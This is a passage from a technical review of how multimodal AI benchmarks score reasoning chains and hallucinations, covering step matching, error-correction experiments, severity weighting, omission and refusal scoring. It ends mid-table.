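*Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) introduces CRYSTAL, a benchmark of 6,372 questions with much longer reference chains. Four open models each drafted steps for every question. Software grouped steps with similar meanings and kept one from each group, and then a fifth model and a human annotator checked the result. To score a chain, a small language model turns each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A step can match a reference step if their similarity is at least 0.35 out of a maximum of 1.

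The choice of reference and matching rule can reverse the result. GPT-5's recall is higher than its precision on MM-THEBench and far lower on CRYSTAL:

| Benchmark | Average reference | A step counts towards precision if | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-THEBench | 4.2 steps | It is the best match for a reference step | GPT-5 | 39.6% | 59.2% |
| MME-CoT | 4.6 steps | It matches the reference or is correct in itself | GPT-4o | 85.4% | 51.2% |
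| CRYSTAL | 11.6 steps | Its meaning is similar enough to a reference step | GPT-5 | 92.5% | 47.9% |

Barrios and Jin conclude that models "cherry-pick", writing a few safe steps and leaving out the rest. Nineteen of the 20 models they tested had higher precision than recall. But GPT-5 wrote 5.3 steps per question on average, so it could have matched at most about half the steps in an average reference. A competent solver may not need to write down some of the missing steps. For example, the reference for a question about whether a photograph of a keyboard shows the letter Z has ten steps, several of which list other keys.

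The high precision is also doubtful. LLaVA-v1.6-7B had a step precision of 96.1% but answered only 24.7% of the questions correctly. It may have written true steps and stopped too early, but some false steps may also have been counted as correct. Similarity of meaning is a weak test of truth, since "the north bar is at 47" and "the north bar is at 42" are nearly the same sentence. An annotator who checked 100 pairs of steps rejected 16 of the 53 that the software had accepted. The sample was chosen to include many borderline pairs, so the usual rate of false matches is probably lower.

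CRYSTAL also scores the order of the steps. It finds the largest set of matched steps that appear in the same order as in the reference, and divides its size by the number of matched steps. This share then reduces the F1 score:

ordered F1 = F1 × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of matched steps in order)

If a model reads the south bar before the north bar and then subtracts, two of its three matched steps are in order and it loses 10% of its F1. But the two readings can come in either order, as long as the subtraction follows both. Barrios and Jin acknowledge that the measure does not account for dependencies between steps. Their finding that the best models keep fewer than 60% of matched steps in order is therefore weak evidence of disordered reasoning.

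### Errors in the references and the advantage of their author

A mistake in a reference chain penalises correct models. The MM-THEBench team inspected a 10% sample of each annotator's work. If fewer than 10% of the sampled items broke the guidelines, the team corrected those items and accepted the rest without further checks. Between 10% and 30%, the annotator had to revise everything, and above 30% the team discarded the work and had it redone. In the final check, also on a 10% sample, the team accepted any fault rate below 30%. That sample would contain 134 questions, so up to 40 could have been faulty. The actual share may be much lower, and some faults may be minor, but the limit is loose for a benchmark that ranks models by differences of a few points.

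The model that drafted the references may also have an advantage, because its chains are likely to solve problems the same way and divide the work into similar steps. That model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranks third in accuracy on the image questions but first on every process measure: step precision, recall and F1, all three rubric categories and the H-score. Huang and colleagues treat its results mainly as a check on the annotations rather than as evidence of better reasoning.

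Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family, may benefit as well. It was less accurate than GPT-5 (65.4% against 67.9%) but scored higher on the rubric for knowledge (86.2 against 81.7), perception (75.9 against 68.4) and reasoning (80.0 against 77.0). Both models wrote their steps in response to a prompt, so access to the chain does not explain the difference. Flash may instead have explained its reasoning better, but testing this would require a reference from another developer's model. CRYSTAL avoids the most direct form of this problem for commercial models, because none of the commercial models it tests helped to draft its references.

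### Steps that are useful but hallucinated

A step can reach a correct result from false premises, as the subtraction of 35 from 47 does. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DRT*, count such steps explicitly. They train Qwen3-VL-8B to write short, structured chains, and a larger Qwen model compares each chain with a reference that GPT-5.1 wrote. This judge makes four counts:

- Matched steps are reference steps whose result the chain reproduces.
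- Hallucinated matched steps are those that reach the result through an invented value or unsupported assumption.
- Effective steps are distinct steps that help to reach the solution, whether or not they are in the reference.
- Exploratory steps are valid extra work, such as checking a result or ruling out an alternative.

The first two counts determine the main part of the training reward. A right answer is worth 0.9. A wrong answer earns 0.8 multiplied by the share of reference steps matched. Hallucination then reduces either amount:

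main reward = amount earned × (1 − 0.5 × hallucinated matched steps ÷ matched steps)

In the chart example, the model that misread both bars has one matched step, the difference of 12, and that step is hallucinated. Its reward is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The model that read both bars correctly but answered 13 has two matched steps out of three, neither hallucinated, so its reward is 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53. The model with the wrong answer gets a higher reward, whereas checking only the final answer would rank it lower.

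To analyse the trained models, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 count effective steps on 4,671 questions, with instructions to include any step that reached a useful intermediate result, even by guessing. A separate hallucination ratio gives the share of effective steps that contain such guesses or inventions. After the first stage of training, in which the model imitated short chains, it wrote about as many effective steps as the original model except on hard questions. But its hallucination ratio rose, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 65.9% to 61.7%. Most of this damage would not have been visible from the number of effective steps alone. Rewarding individual steps in the second stage lowered the ratio, and accuracy reached 67.2% with the full reward.

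The ratio still does not count false statements in steps that do not advance the solution, such as the remark about blue bars. The counts also vary between judges. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rescored chains whose references averaged 7.5 steps, their counts differed from the Qwen judge's by an average of 1.1 to 1.7 matched steps and 0.5 to 0.8 hallucinated steps per chain. A difference of one hallucinated step between two individual chains could therefore come from the choice of judge.

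## Finding which error caused the wrong answer

An error in a reasoning chain can leave the answer unchanged, as the two misreadings in the chart example did. To test whether an error changed the answer, an evaluator corrects it, lets the model continue from there and compares the new answer with the original.

### Why a correlation does not settle it

Counting how often errors and wrong answers occur together is easier than finding which error caused a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues did this count for MM-THEBench and found that reasoning errors are more strongly associated with wrong answers than perception errors are. But a hard question can produce both a faulty step and a wrong answer without one causing the other. A model may also settle on an answer early and then write faulty steps to justify it.

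The two kinds of error also tend to occur together. In MM-THEBench, chains with both were more common than chains with only one. If a model misreads a bar and then draws a bad conclusion from it, you can't tell from the count whether the conclusion would have been sound with the right value.

Knowing where errors tend to occur also does not show which one caused the wrong answer. In *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain models were about each next word and found that over 70% of errors came right after transition words, such as "However", where uncertainty was high. A checker could look there first. But a model may write "However" because its reasoning has already gone wrong, and an error that follows the word may leave the answer unchanged.

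### Questions whose images the models describe correctly

One way to separate reasoning from perception is to keep only questions on which perception succeeds. *MIRAGE* (Dong, Ni and colleagues, 2025) started with about 18,000 questions from public datasets and the internet. Three open models described each image, and DeepSeek-V3 checked the descriptions. The researchers kept questions for which the descriptions were consistently accurate but the models often reasoned wrongly. After balancing the topics, they had 1,329 questions on geometry, algebra, arithmetic, science, statistics, logic and spatial reasoning.

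A judge model compares each chain with a reference and looks for five types of error. The table gives the percentage of questions on which three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL made each type:

| Type | Meaning | 3B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | Invalid or inconsistent reasoning | 78.9 | 64.7 | 47.7 |
| Factuality | False claims about scientific principles or established knowledge | 60.1 | 45.7 | 33.7 |
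| Spatial | Mistakes about shapes, spatial relationships or visual operations | 36.7 | 33.4 | 29.2 |
| Context | Steps that conflict with the final answer | 37.9 | 29.3 | 21.6 |
| Fabrication | Invented values, objects or relationships | 38.1 | 25.5 | 16.5 |

Spatial errors fell by only a fifth from the smallest model to the largest, while every other type fell by about 40% or more. Dong and colleagues conclude that larger models do not reason much better about space. The paper gives two different figures for the 7B model's logical errors, one of them 68.9%, so small differences in these rates mean little.

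The benchmark scores each response in three ways. Accuracy measures whether the final answer is correct. Two F1 scores measure how well the chain's steps and intermediate claims match those in the reference. For the "LLMs Hallucination Score", where higher is better despite the name, three judge models mark the whole chain on five qualities, including factual accuracy and logical consistency. Each judge does this against three wordings of the reference, and the score is the average of all 45 marks.

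OpenAI's o1 had the highest accuracy (49.7%), just ahead of Gemini 2 Flash Thinking (47.6%). But o1's step F1 (41.3% against 51.5%) and hallucination score (0.62 against 0.75) were lower. Dong and colleagues suggest that o1 wrote shorter, more summarised chains, which covered fewer of the reference steps. Its lower scores are therefore only weak evidence that it made more errors.

The selection only approximately controls for perception errors. DeepSeek-V3 processes only text, so it could not compare the descriptions with the images directly. An accurate description can also omit the value needed to answer the question. Some of the values labelled as fabricated may therefore be misreadings. The benchmark also cannot measure what share of all wrong answers comes from reasoning errors, because the researchers removed questions on which perception failed.

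Dong and colleagues also took about 10% of the questions that models commonly got wrong, corrected the reasoning chains by hand and asked two models to reconsider their answers. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 12.1% to 68.5%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rose from 10.4% to 72.4%.

The gains are large enough to suggest that the faulty chains contributed to the wrong answers, but they do not show which step did. A corrected chain contains every intermediate result, so the model may have had little left to work out. Part of the gain could also come from asking the model to reconsider, since a warning alone produced most of the improvement in the HalluScope experiment. Asking the models to reconsider their uncorrected chains would show how much of the gain came from the corrections.

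### Correcting one stage of the chain

A more specific test corrects only part of the chain. *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 7,031 questions from four medical datasets. Models answered in three stages: describing the image (visual recognition), giving the relevant medical facts (knowledge recall), and combining the two to reach an answer (reasoning integration). Qwen3.5-Plus wrote a reference for each stage, and a judge model kept only the complete sets that supported the correct answer.

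The researchers made three replacements:

- They gave the model the reference description, and it wrote the knowledge, reasoning and answer itself.
- They kept the model's own description but gave it the reference knowledge, and it wrote the reasoning and answer.
- They gave it both references, and it wrote only the reasoning and answer.

The effect of a replacement is the change in accuracy:

gain = accuracy after replacement − original accuracy

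The table shows averages over 11 models. Each error column gives the percentage of questions on which the judge found an error in that stage, and the gains are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Visual errors | Knowledge errors | Gain from description | Gain from knowledge | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 42.9 | 13.7 | 15.5 | 4.6 | 20.0 |
| PathVQA | 45.6 | 18.6 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
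| MedFrameQA | 48.9 | 22.9 | 13.2 | 15.7 | 24.7 |
| MedXpertQA | 60.8 | 43.1 | 13.8 | 33.4 | 43.4 |

The most common errors did not always have the largest effect on accuracy. On MedXpertQA, visual errors were more common than knowledge errors, but correcting the knowledge errors raised accuracy more than twice as much as correcting the visual ones. One likely reason is that a description counts as wrong if it contains any materially false detail, even one that the question does not depend on.

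After Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on reference knowledge alone, its visual error rate on PathVQA rose from 34.7% to 44.8%, but its accuracy also rose, from 72.7% to 75.6%.

Accuracy can rise on average even when some answers get worse. On MedXpertQA, the reference description fixed 42% of the wrong answers but broke 22% of the right ones. The reference knowledge fixed 64% and broke 10%. Some of the broken answers may have been right only because two errors cancelled out. Others may have changed by chance, since the models generated their chains with some randomness. Rerunning each model from its own unchanged stage would show how many answers change by chance.

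### A hip X-ray

In one MedXpertQA question, an adolescent boy has injured his hip at a track competition, and the model has to name the muscle responsible. The X-ray shows a small bone fragment just below the anterior inferior iliac spine, a bony point at the front of the pelvis. The correct answer is the rectus femoris, a thigh muscle that attaches there and pulled the fragment off.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B described a fracture of the femoral neck, near the top of the thigh bone. It then wrote that the gluteus medius, a muscle at the side of the hip, is prone to injury, and gave that muscle as its answer.

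Yang and colleagues first replaced the knowledge stage with a correct list of which muscles attach where. The model still relied on its own description of a femoral neck fracture, so it again answered "gluteus medius", a muscle that attaches near that area. When they also corrected the description, the model matched the fragment to the rectus femoris and answered correctly.

Correcting the knowledge alone did not fix the answer in this case. Yang and colleagues call it a coupled failure of vision and knowledge, but they do not report the result of replacing only the description. If that had fixed the answer, the knowledge error would not have mattered.

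It also shows how a corrected stage can give away the answer. The reference description names the spot where the bone broke, and the reference knowledge names the muscle attached to that spot. With both, the model only has to match two phrases. Besides correcting a false statement, the reference knowledge gives the attachment point of the muscle in every answer option. The gains in the table therefore reflect both removing errors and adding useful information. A stricter test would change only the false statement in the model's text.

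The references may contain errors. The judge checked that they were complete and supported the right answer, but a description with a false detail could pass that check.

### Are reasoning errors the main problem?

With both reference stages in place, the judge found reasoning errors in an average of only 5% to 14% of chains, depending on the dataset. Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not the main bottleneck. This seems to conflict with the results from MM-THEBench, where reasoning errors were more closely linked to wrong answers.

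Both findings can be true. Huang and colleagues counted reasoning errors in chains that models wrote without help, including any errors that began with a misreading. Yang and colleagues counted the errors that remained after the model received a correct description and correct facts. The questions also differ, since MM-THEBench includes mathematical and spatial puzzles that require longer inferences than many questions about medical images.

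ClinHallu also doesn't test the reasoning stage directly. Replacing the model's reasoning with the reference reasoning would reveal the answer, because the reference reasoning ends by stating it. An evaluator who wants to know which kind of error matters most for a particular use has to run the test on questions from that use.

### Errors that interact

The effect of correcting one error can depend on whether the others remain. In the chart example, correcting the two readings separately and together gives four results:

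| Readings corrected | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47 − 35 | 12 (right) |
| North only | 42 − 35 | 7 (wrong) |
| South only | 47 − 30 | 17 (wrong) |
| Both | 42 − 30 | 12 (right) |

Replacing the whole visual stage would correct both misreadings at once, and the evaluator would conclude that they had no effect. Correcting either one alone would make the answer wrong. The evaluator needs all four results (correcting neither, each one alone, and both) to see that the errors cancel out. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional error, so a chain with ten errors has 1,024. A practical compromise is to correct each error alone and then all of them together.

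In the medical data, the separate gains usually add up to more than the joint gain. On MedFrameQA, the separate gains total 28.9 points, but replacing both stages gained only 24.7. This suggests that either correction alone was enough for some questions. Other questions may need both, and an average can hide these cases. It is more informative to report how many questions each correction fixes alone and how many need both.

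A replacement can also disrupt the model. MedGemma-4B gained 24.7 points on MedXpertQA with the reference knowledge, but only 8.6 with the knowledge and description together. Yang and colleagues found that it often failed to complete its reasoning chain after a replacement, so the gain may have been smaller because the model had trouble continuing from text it had not written.

### Editing the detail that the answer depends on

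An evaluator can also change the image instead of the chain and see whether the answer changes accordingly. *VFaith* (Yu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) did this for more than 600 questions from two existing datasets. A model first marked the visual details it used to answer a question. Gemini 2.5 Pro then proposed an edit that would make a different answer correct, and an image editor made it. People checked that the old answer was now wrong and that one of the other options was right.

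Accuracy fell for every model, though often by only a few points. To see whether models were repeating their old answers, Yu and colleagues took the questions that a model got right before the edit and wrong afterwards:

repeat ratio = questions on which the model kept its old answer ÷ all questions that went from right to wrong

If a model gets 20 questions wrong that it previously got right, and repeats its old answer on 16 of them, the ratio is 80%. A separate test of 91 questions asked models to choose the correct description of the edited detail. The table shows the results for five of the models, in per cent:

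| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Repeat ratio | Describing the edited detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.0 | 82.8 | 86.4 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 75.6 | 87.0 | 36.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 37.4 |
| InternVL3-78B | 78.3 | 60.4 | 80.5 | 46.2 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 67.3 | 66.6 | 76.8 | 37.4 |

The high repeat ratios mean that most of the mistakes on edited questions repeated the answers the models had given before the edit. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen similar questions in training. But a model that missed the edit would also repeat its answer without having memorised anything, because the rest of the image was nearly unchanged. The low scores on the 91 questions suggest that models often missed edits. The ratio also covers few questions. Gemini got only 17% of the edited questions wrong, so its ratio covers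 at most about 115 of them.

The change in accuracy is an imperfect measure too, because an edit can make a question easier. Claude's accuracy on questions about text in images rose from 80.9% to 89.7% after editing. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some edits rendered details poorly and that verifying whether the edits made sense was hard.

High accuracy on the original images does not prove that a model used them. *MIRAGE* (2026), a different work from the benchmark of the same name by Dong and colleagues, tested this by removing the images. More than half of the accuracy remained for every combination of model and benchmark, although lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions would account for some of it.

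### Images that defy common sense

In *FREAK*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) made the conflict between a model's prior knowledge and the image more explicit. They generated realistic images of ordinary objects and then edited one detail to contradict common sense, such as a traffic light with red at the bottom and green at the top. Each multiple-choice question includes the answer that common sense would suggest, so a wrong choice can show whether the model relied on prior knowledge. The benchmark has 1,799 questions, 799 of them open-ended.

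People who did not know the purpose of the test answered 86.7% of the questions correctly, so most of the edited details were visible. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 45.5%. It gave the common-sense answer on 40.3% of the questions, and these answers made up about three-quarters of its mistakes.

For a subset of the questions, Yin and colleagues compared each edited image with its normal version. InternVL3-38B answered 93.6% correctly on the normal images and 44.0% on the edited ones. A model could also do well on the normal images by ignoring them and relying on common sense, so the 93.6% is not strong evidence of good perception.

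The edits still influenced the models on questions they got wrong, but not enough to change their choice. On these questions, switching from the normal image to the edited one lowered the average probability of the common-sense option by 11%. The probability of the correct option rose far more than that of the other two. A test that scores only the final choice would not distinguish these cases from ones where the model did not see the edit at all.

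Yin and colleagues note that image editing may leave subtle traces that affect models. The images were also designed to mislead, so a score of 45% does not estimate how often a model would misread ordinary photographs.

### Whether reasoning corrects the first impression

On FREAK, accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 8.2 points for ten of 11 models when they reasoned more before answering. Yin and colleagues compared each model with and without prompting it to reason, except OpenAI's o3, which they tested at low and high reasoning effort. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy fell from 39.4% to 33.4%. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash improved, from 38.1% to 40.0%.

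The researchers recorded the probability of the correct option after each reasoning step for three model families. In over 70% of the failures, the model favoured a wrong option from the start, and its reasoning reinforced that choice. In the rest, it first favoured the correct option but switched after writing something false late in its reasoning. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking's patterns varied more, but about 77% of its errors also began with a wrong choice that reasoning did not change.

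In most of these failures, then, the model had already made the mistake before it wrote any reasoning. False statements later in the chain may repeat or justify the wrong choice without having caused it. A late false statement is more likely to be the cause if the model favoured the right answer until then, but confirming this requires removing the statement and letting the model continue.

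## Grading severity and combining marks into a score

Correcting an error and rerunning the model shows how the error affected the output, but it takes extra runs for every reasoning chain. Some evaluations instead have a judge estimate how serious each error is, then combine the estimates into a score. Two reasonable formulas for combining them can rank the same responses in opposite orders.

### Four scores for the same response

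Zhou and colleagues score responses to UniHall questions in four ways. Each score runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

The Generic Hallucination Rate (GHR) averages a yes-or-no label over all questions. For open-ended questions, software compares the response with a list of known wrong answers, and a GPT judge looks for matches that the software missed. A match counts as 1 and anything else as 0, so an unlisted mistake can score 0. The average question has only 0.84 listed wrong answers.

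The Breakdown Hallucination Rate (BHR) works on claims. Rule-based software splits the response and checks each claim against the reference answers, the instructions, outside knowledge and facts about the image:

BHR = contradicted or unsupported claims ÷ all claims

The Structured Hallucination Rate (SHR) hands the splitting and most of the checking to a GPT judge, which also gives each claim a severity from 0 to 1:

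SHR = sum of severities ÷ number of claims

A GPT judge grades the whole response from 0 to 10 without splitting it, and the General Hallucination Score (GHS) is that grade divided by 10.

Suppose a user photographs a medicine bottle and asks how to take the tablets. Two responses make eight claims each. Response A gets the colour of the cap wrong (severity 0.2) and doubles the dose (0.9). Response B gets the dose right but makes four minor mistakes about the bottle (0.2 each). If both match a listed wrong answer, they score as follows:

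| Measure | Response A | Response B | Worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label (GHR) | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Share of false claims (BHR) | 2/8 = 0.25 | 4/8 = 0.50 | B |
| Severity-weighted share (SHR) | 1.1/8 = 0.14 | 0.8/8 = 0.10 | A |
| Worst single error | 0.9 | 0.2 | A |

Nobody can calculate the GHS from these numbers, because it depends on the judge's overall impression.

### What an average hides

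SHR ranks the doubled dose as only slightly worse, and extra text can reverse the order. If response A adds eight true statements about the bottle, its SHR falls to 1.1/16 = 0.07, below B's 0.10, even though its advice is just as dangerous.

The severity of the worst error, which is not one of UniHall's measures, stays at 0.9 however much the model adds. But it doesn't distinguish one dangerous error from five, and one mistaken grade from the judge can determine the result. An evaluator can report the number of errors above a fixed severity, such as 0.7, alongside the average.

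The choice of measure also affects conclusions about reasoning. In the earlier comparison of MiMo-VL-7B with thinking on and off, GHR barely changed for the version trained with reinforcement learning. With thinking on, its SHR improved from 43.8% to 41.3%, but its BHR worsened from 50.7% to 58.2%. Part of that rise came from yes-or-no questions, where BHR rose from 21.1% to 32.8% while GHR fell from 21.1% to 17.1%. A yes-or-no answer contains little to split into claims, so the rule-based software may have handled the longer output badly. Zhou and colleagues say its claim extraction is brittle when the wording varies.

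### Weighting by the risk of the question

UniHall's annotators also gave each question a risk level from 1 to 5 for the harm a wrong answer could do. Asking for the colour of a car has a risk of 1. Any of the four measures can use these levels as weights:

weighted score = sum of (risk × score) ÷ sum of risks

Suppose a model scores 0.1 on the car question, which has a risk of 1, and 0.5 on the medicine question, which has a risk of 5. The plain average is 0.30, but the average weighted by risk is (1 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.5) ÷ 6 = 0.43.

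The weight applies to the question, not to each error, so with BHR the wrong cap colour in the medicine answer still counts as much as the doubled dose. The formula also treats a risk of 5 as exactly five times as bad as a risk of 1, although the annotators only chose levels on a scale.

### Agreement with human annotators

Zhou and colleagues compared the measures with human annotations. The precision column is calculated from the recall and F1 they report, so it is approximate.

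| Measure | Kappa | Recall | Precision | Kappa with risk weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHS (whole-response grade) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| GHR (yes-or-no label) | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| BHR (share of false claims) | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| SHR (severity-weighted share) | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.55 to 0.73, depending on which model wrote the responses. The holistic grade is therefore at the bottom of the human range, and the claim-based measures are well below it. According to the paper's appendix, SHR agrees with people better than rule-based claim measures do, but in these figures it agrees less well. Risk weighting helped only the holistic grade.

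Zhou and colleagues conclude that people judge severity by overall intuition, which a single grade matches better than a count of claims. That would explain the ranking, but so would noise from splitting and checking claims. The claim-based measures caught most of the responses that people marked as hallucinated, but people had accepted more than half of the responses these measures flagged. BHR counts unsupported claims as errors, so it can flag a correct answer for including a true detail that the reference doesn't mention.

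The human labels may also favour whole-response measures, since Zhou and colleagues do not say whether annotators judged whole responses or single claims. Kappa needs yes-or-no labels, so the kappa for a graded measure depends on the cut-off above which a score counts as a hallucination.

An evaluator could separate these explanations by having people judge the same responses twice, once as a whole and once claim by claim. If BHR agreed well with the claim-by-claim verdicts, the low kappa would come mainly from the type of label. If it agreed poorly with those too, the problem would be in how claims are split or checked. Until someone runs such a test, the figures support using a holistic grade to predict people's overall impression, but they don't show that it is better at finding the errors in a response.

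### What counts as severe

The judge assigns SHR's severities, and the formula doesn't define what 0.2 or 0.9 means. In one UniHall example, Gemini 3 Pro identified a flying bluebird as a male eastern bluebird and mentioned a rusty-orange chest that isn't clearly visible. The response received the maximum SHR of 1.0, although the mistake would harm hardly anyone.

Other scales define their levels, but they measure different things. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) grades errors by how much they change the understanding of the scene or the answer. A minor error (1 point) leaves the main understanding of the scene intact, a moderate one (2 points) changes part of it, and a major one (3 points) substantially changes the answer. If an evaluator adds up the points, three minor errors, such as wrong background colours, count as much as one major error, such as a wrong central object.

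*Tone Matters* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 for questions about something missing from the image or illegible. GPT-4o-mini grades how confident and specific the invented answer is. It doesn't receive the image, but its prompt includes the fact that the item is missing or illegible. On this scale, a precise invented phone number is more severe than a vague guess about a dose, even though the guess could do more harm.

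If severity depends on how much an error affects the answer, the two misread bars in the chart example would be minor errors for the question about the difference and serious ones for a question about the total. Anyone grading a reasoning chain has to decide whether severity means this effect on the answer or the harm the statement could do if someone relied on it.

Medical scales usually grade errors by the harm they could cause. *HalluCXR* has three levels for errors about chest X-rays: no clinical impact, unnecessary follow-up, and wrong treatment or a missed finding. Reporting a collapsed lung on a normal X-ray is at the highest level because it could lead a doctor to insert an unnecessary chest tube.

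Ranking models by their rate of severe errors instead of their overall hallucination rate can reverse the order. LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated in 67.1% of its responses and Gemini 3 Flash in 71.2%, but 74.7% of LLaVA-NeXT's responses contained a severe error, compared with 43.0% of Gemini's. LLaVA-NeXT's severe rate is higher than its overall rate because keyword matching produced the overall rate, while a judge model that also looks for errors of location and reasoning produced the severe rate. The judge was a Gemini model, which might favour Gemini's responses. When GPT-5.1 also judged a sample, the two judges' highest-severity ratings matched in 76.1% of cases.

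The judge's severity rating was within one level of the human rating in 97.1% of 175 samples. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because on a three-level scale a judge that always chose the middle level would meet this standard 100% of the time.

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AnesTRACE*, keep severe errors out of the average altogether. Their benchmark tests decisions during anaesthesia, and its safety scale has four levels: safe, minor, major and critical. Unsafe actions, harmful delays and omissions with serious consequences all count. The researchers report the share of major and critical errors separately from the average for correctness, use of evidence and completeness. These are the results for decisions over several steps, which the models make from text:

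| Model | Average quality | Major or critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 82.7 | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.0 | 19.2% |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 79.4 | 24.3% |

DeepSeek and Claude have almost the same average quality, but Claude made about 1.25 times as many serious errors. Even the best model made a serious error in more than a sixth of its decisions, which readers can't tell from an average of 82.7.

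OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) similarly separates two measures of factual errors in text. One is the share of claims with a minor or major error, and the other is the share of responses with at least one major error.

### Saying less to avoid errors

All these scores can reward a model for leaving things out. If response A said only "These are tablets", it would contain no errors but wouldn't help the user.

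Yin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PLANE*, pair a hallucination rate with a coverage rate in a benchmark called GIFT. People annotated 206 images with 2,120 facts about objects, attributes and relations. Models describe each image in as much detail as possible, software extracts facts from the description, and a judge trained for the task marks the false ones:

hallucination rate = false facts in the descriptions ÷ all facts in the descriptions

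coverage rate = facts in the descriptions not marked false ÷ facts that people annotated

The researchers also ran the models on AMBER, which measures the share of descriptions that contain an invented object. The table gives the results for three older models, in per cent:

| Model | GIFT hallucination rate | GIFT coverage | AMBER descriptions with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Gemini | 18.6 | 83.8 | 54.3 |
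| Otter | 21.8 | 25.6 | 19.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.4 | 53.0 | 36.5 |

Otter has a slightly lower hallucination rate than LLaVA-1.5 but covers half as much. Otter looks by far the best and Mini-Gemini the worst on AMBER's response-level measure, but Mini-Gemini does best on both GIFT measures. The GIFT rates imply that Mini-Gemini gave about 8.6 correct facts and 2.0 false ones per image, compared with 2.6 and 0.7 for Otter. Mini-Gemini's longer descriptions have more chances to contain an error. The two benchmarks use different images, so length may not fully explain the reversed ranking.

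GIFT's coverage rate counts the facts in the model's description rather than the annotated facts that the description includes. A model can therefore raise its coverage by repeating a true statement in different words, in principle to more than 100%. Counting each annotated fact at most once would prevent this.

Omissions can also be the most harmful errors. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) counts missed findings as hallucinations because reports inform decisions about biopsies and treatment. In *HalluCXR*, omissions made up 30% of all errors. BiomedCLIP, which selects findings from a fixed list instead of writing text, had the lowest hallucination rate of the six models, but 58% of its errors were omissions. Across all six models, 75% of fractures and 71% of collapsed lungs went unmentioned.

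### Combining errors and omissions

Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, combine errors and omissions in a single score. Their benchmark, Meta's GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about everyday images, most of them taken with smart glasses. One asks what a dish is, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it. Each question has a rubric with about 15 checks, and a judge marks every check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted:

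score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

A contradiction lowers the score by subtracting two points from the numerator and counting as two checks in the denominator. Suppose a rubric has six checks. A cautious response that meets three and omits three scores 3/6 = 0.50. A bolder response that meets five and contradicts one scores (5 − 2) ÷ (5 + 2) = 0.43. An empty response scores 0, and one that contradicts every check scores −1.

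The researchers calculate this score separately for three levels of importance, with weights of 0.6 for content a correct answer must contain, 0.3 for content that improves the answer, and 0.1 for background. Adding plenty of history therefore can't make up for misidentifying the dish.

The table shows five of the 14 models, with the checks in per cent:

| Model | GAMUT score | Met | Partly met | Missing | Contradicted |
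|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.2 | 11.5 | 29.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 45.3 | 13.5 | 38.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 29.7 | 12.6 | 54.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0 | 39.4 | 12.1 | 39.8 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13.7 | 27.3 | 10.6 | 50.7 | 11.5 |

GPT-4o contradicts fewer checks than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a score based only on errors would rank it higher. But GPT-4o omits more than half of what a complete answer should contain. Some of these omissions probably come from failing to recognise the object. When the researchers rewrote the questions to name the object, GPT-4o's score rose by 22 points, more than any other model's.

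GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL 235B have nearly the same score, but Qwen meets more checks and also contradicts more, so their order depends on the penalty for contradictions. If all checks count equally, GPT-4o leads by 28 to 26 with a penalty of 2, and Qwen leads by 37 to 33 with a penalty of 1. No experiment can determine the right penalty, because it depends on how much worse a false statement is than a missing one for the people who will use the answer. An evaluator should publish the four percentages so that readers can apply their own penalty.

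GAMUT also misses false statements that no check covers. If a response names an unsuitable dish that isn't on the rubric's list, the score doesn't change. A completeness rubric therefore works best alongside a check of the claims the model made.

### Declining to answer

GAMUT treats a refusal as missing content, which is fair because its questions have answers. UniHall includes questions that a model should decline to answer, such as whether an older woman photographed at dinner with a man is his mother. The two Gemini 3 models replied that it was impossible to tell, while LLaVA-v1.6-34B and InternVL3.5-38B said yes. Across all such questions, even the best model, GPT-5, had a GHR of 68.5%, and several had 100%.

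A score should therefore give credit for declining these questions, but not for declining everything. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), a study of text models, counts both correct answers and correct refusals as accurate. When instructed to abstain if evidence was lacking, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had a hallucination rate of 0% on a 50-item test, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. A second test contained only questions that should be declined, so refusing everything would have earned a perfect score.

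The following invented example has 80 questions with an answer and 20 without:

| Outcome | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 70 | 0 | 60 |
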